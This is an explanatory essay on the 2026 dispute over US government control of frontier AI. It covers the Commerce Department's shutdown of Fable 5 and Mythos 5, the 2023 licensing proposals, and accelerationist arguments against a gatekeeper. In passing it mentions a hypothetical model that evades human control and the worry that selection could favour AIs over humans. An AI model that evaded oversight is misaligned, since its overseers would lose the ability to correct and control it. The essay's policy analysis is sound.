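# The dispute over government control of access to frontier AI: accelerationist and safety-focused objections

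## The two sides and the kinds of control in dispute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Examples in June 2026 included Anthropic's Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic sold to the public. Models do not stay at the frontier for long, so a rule for frontier models covers different products each year. The policy writer Anton Leicht estimates in *Failing the Future* that widely available capabilities trail the leaders by about nine months.

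For years, people debated in hearings and proposals whether anyone should need a government's permission to release or use such a model. In June 2026 the United States government began to control access without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. This was the first time officials had used export controls to govern access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026). Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

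Objections came from two camps that rarely agree. Accelerationists want AI built and spread as fast as possible. Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that outside rules should bind its developers. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that by the end of the month David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI and crypto czar and an ally of the accelerationists, was warning that the administration was straying from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". On the safety side, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* granted that a licensing regime might be necessary but called this one the worst version of it. Sacks objected to the state holding models back, while Transformer objected mostly to how the state had done it.

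### Permission and the alternatives to it

Licensing, in the strict sense, is a legal rule under which nobody may do something until an authority permits it. A restaurant shows how it differs from a government's other tools. Under licensing, the owner may not serve wine until the local authority grants a liquor licence. In testing, an inspector swabs the worktops and posts a hygiene grade in the window, but the restaurant can stay open with a mediocre grade. A reporting rule requires the owner to tell the health department about a case of food poisoning. In an audit, an outside accountant goes through the books each year and signs an opinion on them. Liability means that a diner who fell ill can sue and collect damages.

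Only the liquor licence requires the owner to get permission before opening. But a government can turn a test or an audit into licensing, without announcing it, by making a good result a condition of opening. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* noted that ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order under which federal officials would vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary. By late June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly telling his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" while GPT-5.6 was in preview. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Shakeel Hashim calls the result de facto licensing, because firms need official consent in practice although no law requires it.

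Prior restraint is the official power to stop a release before it happens, as opposed to punishing harm afterwards. The term comes from free-speech law, where American courts distrust orders that forbid a publication in advance. Licensing imposes prior restraint systematically, since everyone must apply for permission. A government can also restrain one release at a time without a standing requirement that anyone ask permission, as in the GPT-5.6 delay. The Fable order was different because Anthropic had put the model on general sale earlier that week. Commerce was in effect recalling a product, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) uses the word "recall".

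A staged release gives a model first to selected users and only later to the public. Developers sometimes choose this themselves, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to a small group because of the model's hacking ability. The government pressed for a staged release of GPT-5.6. The two cases look the same to a customer waiting for access, so it matters who picked the first users and on what grounds.

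Another concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's rules come to serve the firms it regulates. People have suspected this motive since the large laboratories first asked for rules. *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay sympathetic to accelerationism, reports onlookers' complaints that OpenAI and its peers were courting government for this purpose. Hiring can also lead to capture. Celia Ford, writing in the same newsletter issue as Hashim, compared the AI companies' hiring of outside economists and philosophers to the revolving door between agencies and the industries they regulate, because experts who expect a job offer may soften their criticism without noticing.

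### Four points of control

A government can require permission to buy or use AI chips, to train a model, to release it, or to use it. People who favour requiring permission at one of these points often oppose it at another.

Chips are the most familiar of the four. They are physical goods, and until 2026 nearly every application of export law to AI concerned them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public notice and comment, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and officials probably reused the procedure in June. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on the same export rules against Anthropic, though the government had not published its legal basis.

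Control over training applies earlier in development than control over release. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and calling for governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the AI-driven cyberattacks of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. A release permit would have come too late to stop them. MacCarthy and Beier ask for legal oversight of how developers run their experiments, which a legislature could provide without requiring a permit for each training run.

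A mistaken decision to allow a model's release is far harder to undo if the developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy indefinitely. Most frontier developers instead keep the model on their own servers and sell access, which they can withdraw. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the export control list, but Trump rescinded the rule.

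Control over users is the newest of the four and the one Washington relied on most in June. It can be a ban on a class of people, such as foreign nationals, or a list of approved users. As an example of the second, Andrew Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners", including large American firms and government agencies. The law is unsettled. Export controls have not traditionally covered a foreigner's use of software that runs on an American server, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

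In practice, the four points overlap. Commerce's order targeted a class of users and took a product off the market. It also affected development because it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The policy analyst Dean Ball remarked that the order had therefore plausibly, by accident, become the first regulation of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collected Ball's post with others in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*.

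### The accelerationists and their allies

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI developed as fast and as widely as possible and opposes central control of it. It began on Twitter in May 2022 with a post by a user calling himself Beff Jezos, who later admitted the post was partly a joke. The name is a jab at effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that much of the concern about AI catastrophe came from. During 2023 e/acc spread well beyond its founders. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen added the label to their online profiles. That December Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

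The New Atlantis reports that e/acc co-founders Verdon and Bayeslord, a pseudonym, both told followers that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. Opponents tend to assume that e/acc denies the need for any safety work. The founders object to letting fear guide policy, and they trust competition among many AI systems more than they trust a regulator.

Far more people share the movement's conclusions than its philosophy, which in Verdon's version starts from thermodynamics. These allies have the money and the offices. Andreessen belongs to both groups. In July 2024 he and his business partner Ben Horowitz said they supported Trump because of a "little tech" agenda, meaning policies that favour start-ups. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), a hostile account, argues that they wanted access and power all along. Market-minded think tanks such as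 the Mercatus Center at George Mason University belong to the same milieu, though their scholars do not all take the same positions. The milieu also has an electoral arm, Leading the Future, which Leicht describes as a political fund that set out to make legislators afraid of regulating AI. An early target was Alex Bores, the New York politician behind what Leicht calls a moderate state safety law. Bores lost his congressional primary in June 2026, though it is debatable how much the fund's spending contributed.

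The allies are inconsistent from case to case. Sacks warned against restricting access after the GPT-5.6 request, but earlier that month he had defended the order against Anthropic as a reluctant last resort. The investor Jason Calacanis went further and likened Anthropic's model to a machine gun that could not be handed out to everyone. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, had invoked effective accelerationism by name after the 2024 election, but in June 2026 he told Axios that he supports clear regulation and finds it "hard to build when there's a moving target". Many investors evidently object more to unpredictable rules than to regulation itself.

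### The safety side, and those outside both camps

Some safety advocates want licensing by statute, with an agency, published criteria and a right of appeal. Transformer's commentary leans this way, on the ground that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. Anthropic takes a position close to this, saying that government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent statutory process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal in an essay days before the order. Read literally, however, Anthropic's proposal is for a veto, which lets a developer go ahead unless officials object. Licensing makes the developer wait for approval, so a slow or understaffed agency does much more damage than it would under a veto.

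Others want developers to disclose what their models can do and let outsiders audit those claims, but would leave the decision to release with the developer. The consequences of a failed audit would then come from customers, insurers and courts. Some companies also favor this approach. Google's June 2026 policy framework called for audits of frontier models under government oversight. How much this approach differs from licensing depends on what happens to a model that fails its audit.

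A different worry is exclusive access, where one group has AI capabilities that are unavailable to anyone who could hold it in check. That group could be a government, or a developer that keeps its best model to itself. At the end of June 2026, federal agencies and large companies had regained access to Mythos 5, while Fable 5, the public version, remained off. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht accepts that the state will take more control of frontier AI and that the security risks are real, but he fears that the process will leave the technology with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

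One person can hold several of these views at once. In the same essay, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block releases and for protection against political favouritism in how it uses that power.

Some prominent critics fit neither camp. In *Breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Washington had underregulated AI for two years, but he also opposed the Fable order, writing that "this is not the way". Ball is even harder to place. He was the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan and called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Yet he also advises METR, a group that measures what frontier models can do, according to his *Biography*. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he rejects nationalisation, a licensing body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration,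 and a hands-off policy, and proposes that private organisations verify developers' safety claims. He called the order against Anthropic "cartoonish". Within a week he had taken a job at OpenAI (River Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*), whose model the White House would hold back next.

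## The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI

The best-known request for a licensing agency in 2023 came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator Lindsey Graham noted that a commission has to license nuclear power plants, and asked whether Altman's tools should need a licence too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he also agreed that the agency should be able to revoke a licence.

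Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman first proposed the new agency, which would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and ensure that licence holders met safety standards. He then proposed basing those standards on tests for dangerous capabilities. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he preferred to define the licensing threshold by what a model can do rather than the computing power used to build it, but was reluctant to go into detail when Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities worried him.

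The other two witnesses disagreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to write rules for particular uses of AI, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Gary Marcus asked for a safety review before any widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, and for a monitoring body that could recall products. In June 2026 he opposed the Fable 5 order, which amounted to such a recall but was issued without the agency he had asked for.

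### From standards to licences

Two months after the hearing, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, described how such a system might operate. The 24 contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon and one that evades human control. They did not think any model on the market in 2023 met this definition, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

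"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes that developers, independent researchers and consumer representatives agree on safety standards, and that governments fund better tests. At a minimum, a developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities, check how reliably it does what its users intend, let outside experts examine it, and keep monitoring it after release. How the developer may release the model would depend on the results. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no special restriction. An assistant that can read the scientific literature but cannot produce new ideas would call for caution and perhaps a year of monitoring. If a model can help design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, the developer should check customers' identities and forbid some uses. If a system could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer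 should not release it and should consider deleting it.

The second element is information about what developers are doing, which regulators need to write sensible rules. Developers would register and report on their large projects, first voluntarily and later perhaps by law. Audits and whistleblower protections would help catch what the reports leave out. Because thieves and foreign governments might try to obtain these reports, Anderljung and colleagues wanted agencies to collect only what they need and show it to few people.

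The next part of the proposal is enforcement, most of which involves no licence. Companies might begin by certifying themselves. The contributors expected this to be too weak, in which case a supervisory authority could name offenders publicly, fine them, or in extreme cases bar them from the market. These penalties follow a breach, whereas a licence lets the authority act before one.

Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. A deployment licence resembles drug approval, in which a company may sell a medicine only after testing it. They thought this might not be enough, because thieves can take a model before release and companies use new models internally long before the public sees them. A development licence could therefore require good security and a risk assessment before training starts. They found precedents in American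 rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before a test flight, and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, which must register and admit inspectors.

The proposals supported licensing only for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm, and only where other kinds of regulation look inadequate. According to the proposals, the models of 2023 did not meet these two conditions.

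Regulators must also define in advance who needs a development licence. Altman preferred a capability threshold, but nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered a threshold in computing power, for example 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations during training, below which a developer would be exempt. A company can calculate that number beforehand, and a project of that size costs so much that its owner can probably afford to comply. The threshold would become outdated, however, because better methods get more capability out of the same computation. A developer could also publish a model trained just below the threshold for somebody else to train past it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time as one remedy.

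### The safety argument and the later evidence

The argument for licensing, as it emerges from the hearing and the paper, rests on five premises:

1. A new model can have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not foresee.
2. Once a developer has released a model, it is hard to take the model back.
3. Much of the harm would fall on people who neither built the model nor bought it.
4. Competition punishes a firm that holds its product back while rivals sell theirs.
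5. A public authority can judge better than the seller whether a release is safe enough.

These premises support some kind of regulation, but the case for a licence also depends on the claim that punishment after the harm would come too late. Anderljung and colleagues make that claim when they limit their scheme to harms so serious that later remedies would not suffice. No court could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and a bankrupt developer could not pay damages. Someone who expects AI to cause only smaller harms can accept all five premises and still prefer liability to licensing.

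In 2023 the known examples of unforeseen capabilities were mostly harmless, and some were disputed. As language models grew larger, they had suddenly become able to do modular arithmetic or unscramble words, though some researchers doubted that the jumps were real. Users had also found that a model solved problems better if they told it to reason step by step. The AI-driven cyberattacks of summer 2026 are much stronger evidence. Because they happened before the models were released, they support requiring a licence to develop a model more than requiring one to release it. However, Anthropic's own decision to limit Mythos shows that a developer can sometimes catch the danger without a government official.

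The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a developer can quickly withdraw a model from its own servers, but the claim about recall still holds for published or stolen weights. Early in 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Competitors can also copy a capability without the weights. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that competitors commonly reproduced a new result within one to two years, and Leicht more recently put the lag at nine months. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but by either estimate a recall only delays the spread of a capability.

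The least controversial premise was that outsiders bear much of the harm. The cyberattacks fit it, since the target of an attack need not be the developer's customer. Competition is a harder case. Marcus told the senators that competition over search engines had forced Alphabet to rush out products and give safety less weight, but leading firms have since accepted some delay. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale, and OpenAI let the administration review Astra, its newest model in September 2026. The process was voluntary. "But we of course did it," Altman told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). A leading firm with plenty of revenue can accept such delays, and neither case is much evidence of how a firm would behave if it had fallen behind and needed a successful release.

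The weakest premise is that officials judge the danger of a model better than its seller. The seller has an obvious reason to underrate the danger, but it also knows the product best. Anderljung and colleagues accepted this and warned that an agency without enough expertise would depend on the companies it supervised. American experience in 2026 has not supported the premise. Axios reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework for its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether its judgements are sound. Supporters of licensing can fairly answer that Washington did not build what they had proposed, an expert agency applying agreed standards, but that leaves the premise untested.

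### Concentrated power, moats and rigid rules

The fullest reply came in the same month from Jeremy Howard (2023) of fast.ai, a group that promotes wide access to AI. His essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, began as a critical review of the paper. Two of the paper's lead authors had agreed to the review and given him an early copy, and a third contributor, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen the criticism.

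Howard argues that a frontier model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore keep the model itself out of public hands and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's staff will still have the whole model, which they can modify and use to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else will grow. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing fear, that lead will itself become dangerous. Governments and rich companies will train their own models or steal one, and people who want power will seek jobs in the firms that hold the models or the departments that license them. The licensing board could become, in his words, "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

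He also put this as a dilemma. If AI progress levels off, licensing is an unnecessary nuisance, and ordinary liability would be enough. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing hands it to a few organisations, so it does the most damage in the situation its supporters designed it for. Howard had taken a similar line in May, when *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

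Part of Howard's objection assumes broader restrictions than the proposal contained. Anderljung and colleagues would let a developer release a model without special restrictions if tests showed that severe harm was extremely unlikely, so most models would stay available. They also called open publication of models an important public good. Howard's objection still applies to the few models that failed the tests, which would tend to be the most powerful. In June 2026, access to Mythos 5 was restored only to selected institutions, an outcome that resembled his forecast, although no licensing law caused it.

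He proposed regulating the use of AI instead of its development because, he argued, a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. People who do harm with a model would be liable for it, companies that connect AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and laboratories and DNA printers would be better protected. The attacks of summer 2026 make it hard to maintain that a model is harmless until it is used. If an AI laboratory's internal test counts as a use, then rules about use also regulate development.

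Howard also doubted that governments could enforce limits on training, because volunteers might pool the graphics cards in their gaming computers, and the state would have to monitor personal machines to stop them. Anderljung and colleagues had listed the high cost of training among their assumptions. They wrote that if millions of people could build a frontier model, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen defences. So far the assumption has held for the most advanced models. The ones that the US government restricted in 2026 came from two well-funded companies.

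Other critics suspected the motives behind the proposal. They argued that licensing would protect established firms, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that could bankrupt a newcomer. Marc Andreessen made this charge in his essays of 2023, and Howard pointed out that many of the paper's contributors had ties to OpenAI and Google. The contributors acknowledged that regulation can entrench incumbents, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers and action against firms that abuse a dominant position. The evidence on motive is mixed. IBM, also an incumbent, opposed the agency, and OpenAI later dropped its support for licensing when protection from competitors would have been just as useful to it. A licence could shut out newcomers even if everyone who proposed it was sincere.

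Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that rules written too early could lock immature testing methods into law, and that regulators might keep widening their list of dangerous capabilities until it burdened ordinary development. To prevent regulatory capture, they recommended waiting periods before officials take jobs in the industry, rotation of posts, and independent expertise. They also warned that narrow political interests or an authoritarian government could misuse the power to block a model, but left the question of which checks would prevent this to later work. By June 2026 preventing such misuse was a practical problem, as Amodei acknowledged when he called for protection against favouritism.

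### What became of the idea

Altman abandoned the proposal within two years. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate for a hearing about winning the AI race, where he called prior government approval of models "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Tech Policy Press reported the remark as an objection to any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. That would be a bigger retreat, since in 2023 he had supported independent audits as well as licences. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

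Altman has since moved partway back toward his 2023 position. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would have Congress adopt the substance of recent state safety laws, bar states from making their own, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. In September Altman told Axios that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models improved. Such cooperation falls short of the mandatory licence he recommended then.

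The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, wrote the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) as model legislation, a draft statute that it hoped lawmakers would introduce. The draft combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. It was broader than what Altman had described to the senators, and would have let the state control chips as well as models and act quickly in a crisis.

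The Center for AI Policy's revised proposal a year later, *Model Legislation* (2025), kept the permit but based it on audits by independent private organisations. This partly addresses the worry about official incompetence, since the government would no longer need to do all the technical work itself. It also creates a new risk of capture if developers choose and pay their auditors. The permit would still be compulsory, so the change would do little to satisfy accelerationists who object to asking permission at all.

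After 2023, the politics turned against licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contrasts OpenAI's open support for licensing in 2023 with a later federal government that worried about overregulation and fought states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Even proposals that didn't require a licence met fierce resistance, and California's governor vetoed one of them, SB 1047, in 2024. Leading the Future also opposed Alex Bores over a bill much milder than a full permit system.

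Some people who still wanted binding rules looked for something else to regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that statutes cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. Such a law does not require anyone to decide which models are dangerous, and it can cover what a company does before it releases a model. It also does not have to make companies get permission, although Anderljung and colleagues had noted in 2023 that a government could license a company as easily as an activity.

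The requirement for official permission returned in June 2026 with the US government's order against Fable 5. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI noted that people on several sides of the debate were calling the result a de facto licensing regime, and it urged Congress to pass a proper framework. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted governments to develop standards and gather information first, and to require licences only if weaker measures failed, but the US government restricted the models before it had published a standard for them to meet.

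## The accelerationist case against a central gatekeeper

The accelerationists' objections predate the licensing proposals of 2023. In July 2022 Guillaume Verdon, then writing as Beff Jezos, and Bayeslord posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and a wider "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control others' lives.

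Marc Andreessen brought these conclusions to a much larger audience. Three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) attacked the idea as a route to a cartel. That October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) listed Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Together, the founders and Andreessen make four arguments against letting one authority decide who may release a model. The arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

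### Variation and central control

Verdon and Bayeslord begin with thermodynamics. Drawing on the physicist Jeremy England, they claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and dissipate energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all products of this tendency. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and more intelligent civilisations. This conclusion is unjustified, because a physical tendency is not by itself a reason to help it along. People make vaccines against viruses, for example, even though viruses replicate very well. But the case against a gatekeeper doesn't require the physics. It depends only on one claim from biology and one from economics.

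The biological claim is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, named by the statistician Ronald Fisher. As the *Notes* put it, average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple version works for companies. Suppose that companies of type *i* hold a share *x<sub>i</sub>* of a market and grow at a constant rate *f<sub>i</sub>*, and that *f̄* is the average growth rate. Each type's share then changes at the rate *x<sub>i</sub>*(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*), and the average changes at the rate

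Σ *x<sub>i</sub>* *f<sub>i</sub>* (*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*) = Var(*f*).

If companies with half the market grow at 2% a year and the rest grow at 10%, the average growth rate is 6% and the variance is 0.0016. The average rises at a rate equal to the variance, at first 0.16 percentage points a year, as the faster companies gain market share. If a regulator makes every company use a method that yields 6%, the average stays at 6%. Verdon and Bayeslord infer that rules that make developers more alike slow progress.

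The economic claim comes from Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. Andreessen says the centre "knows nothing". Verdon and Bayeslord add that regulators use crude models of a chaotic system, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that a hierarchy fails when its top is corrupted. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon compared this with error correction in quantum computers, his former field. He said the best-performing methods fix faults locally at each level, whereas a single central corrector can bring down the whole machine.

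Verdon wants safeguards. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, that customers would avoid unreliable products, and that independent auditors would appear because buyers want proof.

The biological claim is flawed because Fisher's theorem describes growth, which is not the same as welfare. A company that grows quickly because strangers bear the harm from its accidents also raises the average in the formula. Hayek's argument has a similar limit, since prices reflect the costs that buyers and sellers bear but not the risk to a hospital whose computers are attacked by somebody else's model. Requiring a release permit is also far more limited than planning an economy. The regulator has to judge one hazard, and most of the variety survives if it rejects only a few models. Variation also helps only when people can survive the failures. Rivals can carry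 on after a start-up goes bankrupt, but many may not survive an engineered pandemic.

Much of the accelerationist case therefore depends on whether markets select for safe AI. In *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where safety researchers have long argued about these questions, identifies this as the main disagreement between e/acc and its critics. Fridman asked Verdon about the view of the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who agrees that AI development is an evolutionary process but fears that selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that people keep running the systems that are useful to them, much as they turned wolves into dogs. The comparison is reasonable while people choose which systems to run, but less reassuring if AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors.

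Some of the disagreement is about values. The *Notes* profess no particular allegiance to biological life, and Verdon calls himself one of the movement's post-humanists, although he told Fridman that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI. Anyone who would accept a machine civilisation as humanity's successor has less reason to support a gatekeeper meant to prevent human extinction. Andreessen does not go that far; his manifesto calls the machinery of technology and markets "pro-human".

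Verdon also refuses to put a probability on catastrophe, arguing that small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If so, nobody can be confident that acceleration will turn out well either. He makes an exception for tyranny, which he told Fridman was much more likely than the doomers' scenarios because history has so many examples of it.

### A Second Amendment for AI

In the interview *Guillaume Verdon* (December 2024), the libertarian magazine Reason asked Verdon whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the American constitutional right to keep and bear arms. The question came straight after one about why open-source AI needs no regulation. Verdon explained the analogy the next summer in *Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript* (2025), an interview for The Atlas Society, which promotes the ideas of the novelist Ayn Rand.

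He argues that citizens who own weapons deny the state an absolute monopoly on violence. But control over people, in his view, now depends less on violence than on predicting what they will do and feeding them messages that steer them. Citizens without powerful AI could not resist a government that used it this way. He concludes that individuals need capable AI of their own. Renting it from a central service would not be enough, because whoever ran the service could bias users' thinking almost untraceably.

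Verdon told Fridman that he wanted "separation of AI and state". Even if the current leaders are good people, he said, a centralised structure becomes a target for anyone who wants to take it over. His example was OpenAI, where in November 2023 a few board members had enough power to put the whole company at risk.

Many safety advocates share this fear of exclusive access, but it is less clear that widely distributed AI is a remedy. Deterrence requires an identifiable opponent who has something to lose, so it might restrain a government but not an anonymous attacker with a pathogen. A personal model could help its owner recognise propaganda, but protection from a pandemic takes vaccines and laboratories. The state can also buy far more computing power than any household. Verdon asks only that individuals have "sufficient" AI and does not say how much that is.

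Americans have a right to own guns, but federal law requires owners to register machine guns and since 1986 has barred civilians from buying newly made ones. A right to own AI could likewise coexist with restrictions on the most dangerous models, and the dispute would then be about which models to restrict.

Verdon's argument also requires much more than the absence of a licence. People who rent a model can lose access to it, as Fable 5's users did. To own a model in Verdon's sense, people need published weights and hardware they can afford. He therefore wants open models to stay close behind the leading ones, and his company, Extropic, is designing chips that he says will use far less energy.

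### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen objects to licensing on market grounds, borrowing a model that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983 after watching American regulators at work. Some states had laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while the bootleggers made money, and the two groups did not have to meet or conspire.

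Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s and then to AI. It runs as follows:

1. People who sincerely fear a catastrophe call for restrictions. These are the Baptists, and they give the campaign its moral authority.
2. The heads of large AI companies see that restrictions would keep out competitors, and support them. These are the Bootleggers.
3. The Baptists are naive and the Bootleggers cynical, so the rules that emerge suit the companies.
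4. The established firms become "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", and the Baptists wonder what went wrong.

The last step depends mostly on the fixed costs of compliance. If these are $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue cannot afford them.

Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he points out that the same banks are now much larger. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the largest banks had grown by absorbing failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed, and a bank's size does not show whether the law made it safer.

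The model can explain who will support a rule, but not whether the rule is good. Andreessen accepts this, and says that the Baptists may be right and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. An industry can also become concentrated without licensing. Verdon himself listed three points at which somebody could capture the supply of AI hardware: Nvidia, which designs most of the chips; TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan; and ASML, which builds the machines that TSMC needs. A computing threshold like the one that Anderljung and colleagues considered would exempt small start-ups. Licensing would probably most threaten the companies just behind the leaders, which would be big enough to need a licence but lack the money to wait for one.

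### Classified physics and exported encryption

Andreessen later claimed that officials had told him about the cartel plan. In December 2024 he described to the journalist Bari Weiss meetings with members of the Biden administration that spring. By his account, they said that two or three large companies would dominate AI in close cooperation with the government, and that there was no point in funding start-ups. He said that when he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics, they replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

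The story circulates widely among accelerationists. The Atlas Society's interviewer retold the part about a few favoured companies and added that Andreessen decided to endorse Trump immediately after leaving. Verdon shared the worry but did not claim to have been there. Andreessen also had other reasons for switching sides, including Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires.

The account is more plausible because the power it describes has a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. However, the secrecy never covered whole branches of physics, and universities went on teaching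 and publishing most nuclear science.

The public evidence for the conversation is essentially Andreessen's word, and he did not name the officials. The administration's policies also cast doubt on his account. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but not to obtain a licence. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them. The January 2025 export rule on model weights exempted published ones. None of this shows that Andreessen invented the remark. An official may well have been describing what the state could do in an emergency, and Andreessen may have taken it for a plan.

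The 1990s controls on encryption are a closer precedent than physics, because they applied to software that ordinary companies wanted to sell. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence. Netscape, the browser company that Andreessen co-founded, had to offer foreigners a weakened version of its product. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, for three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad, and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech, although the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

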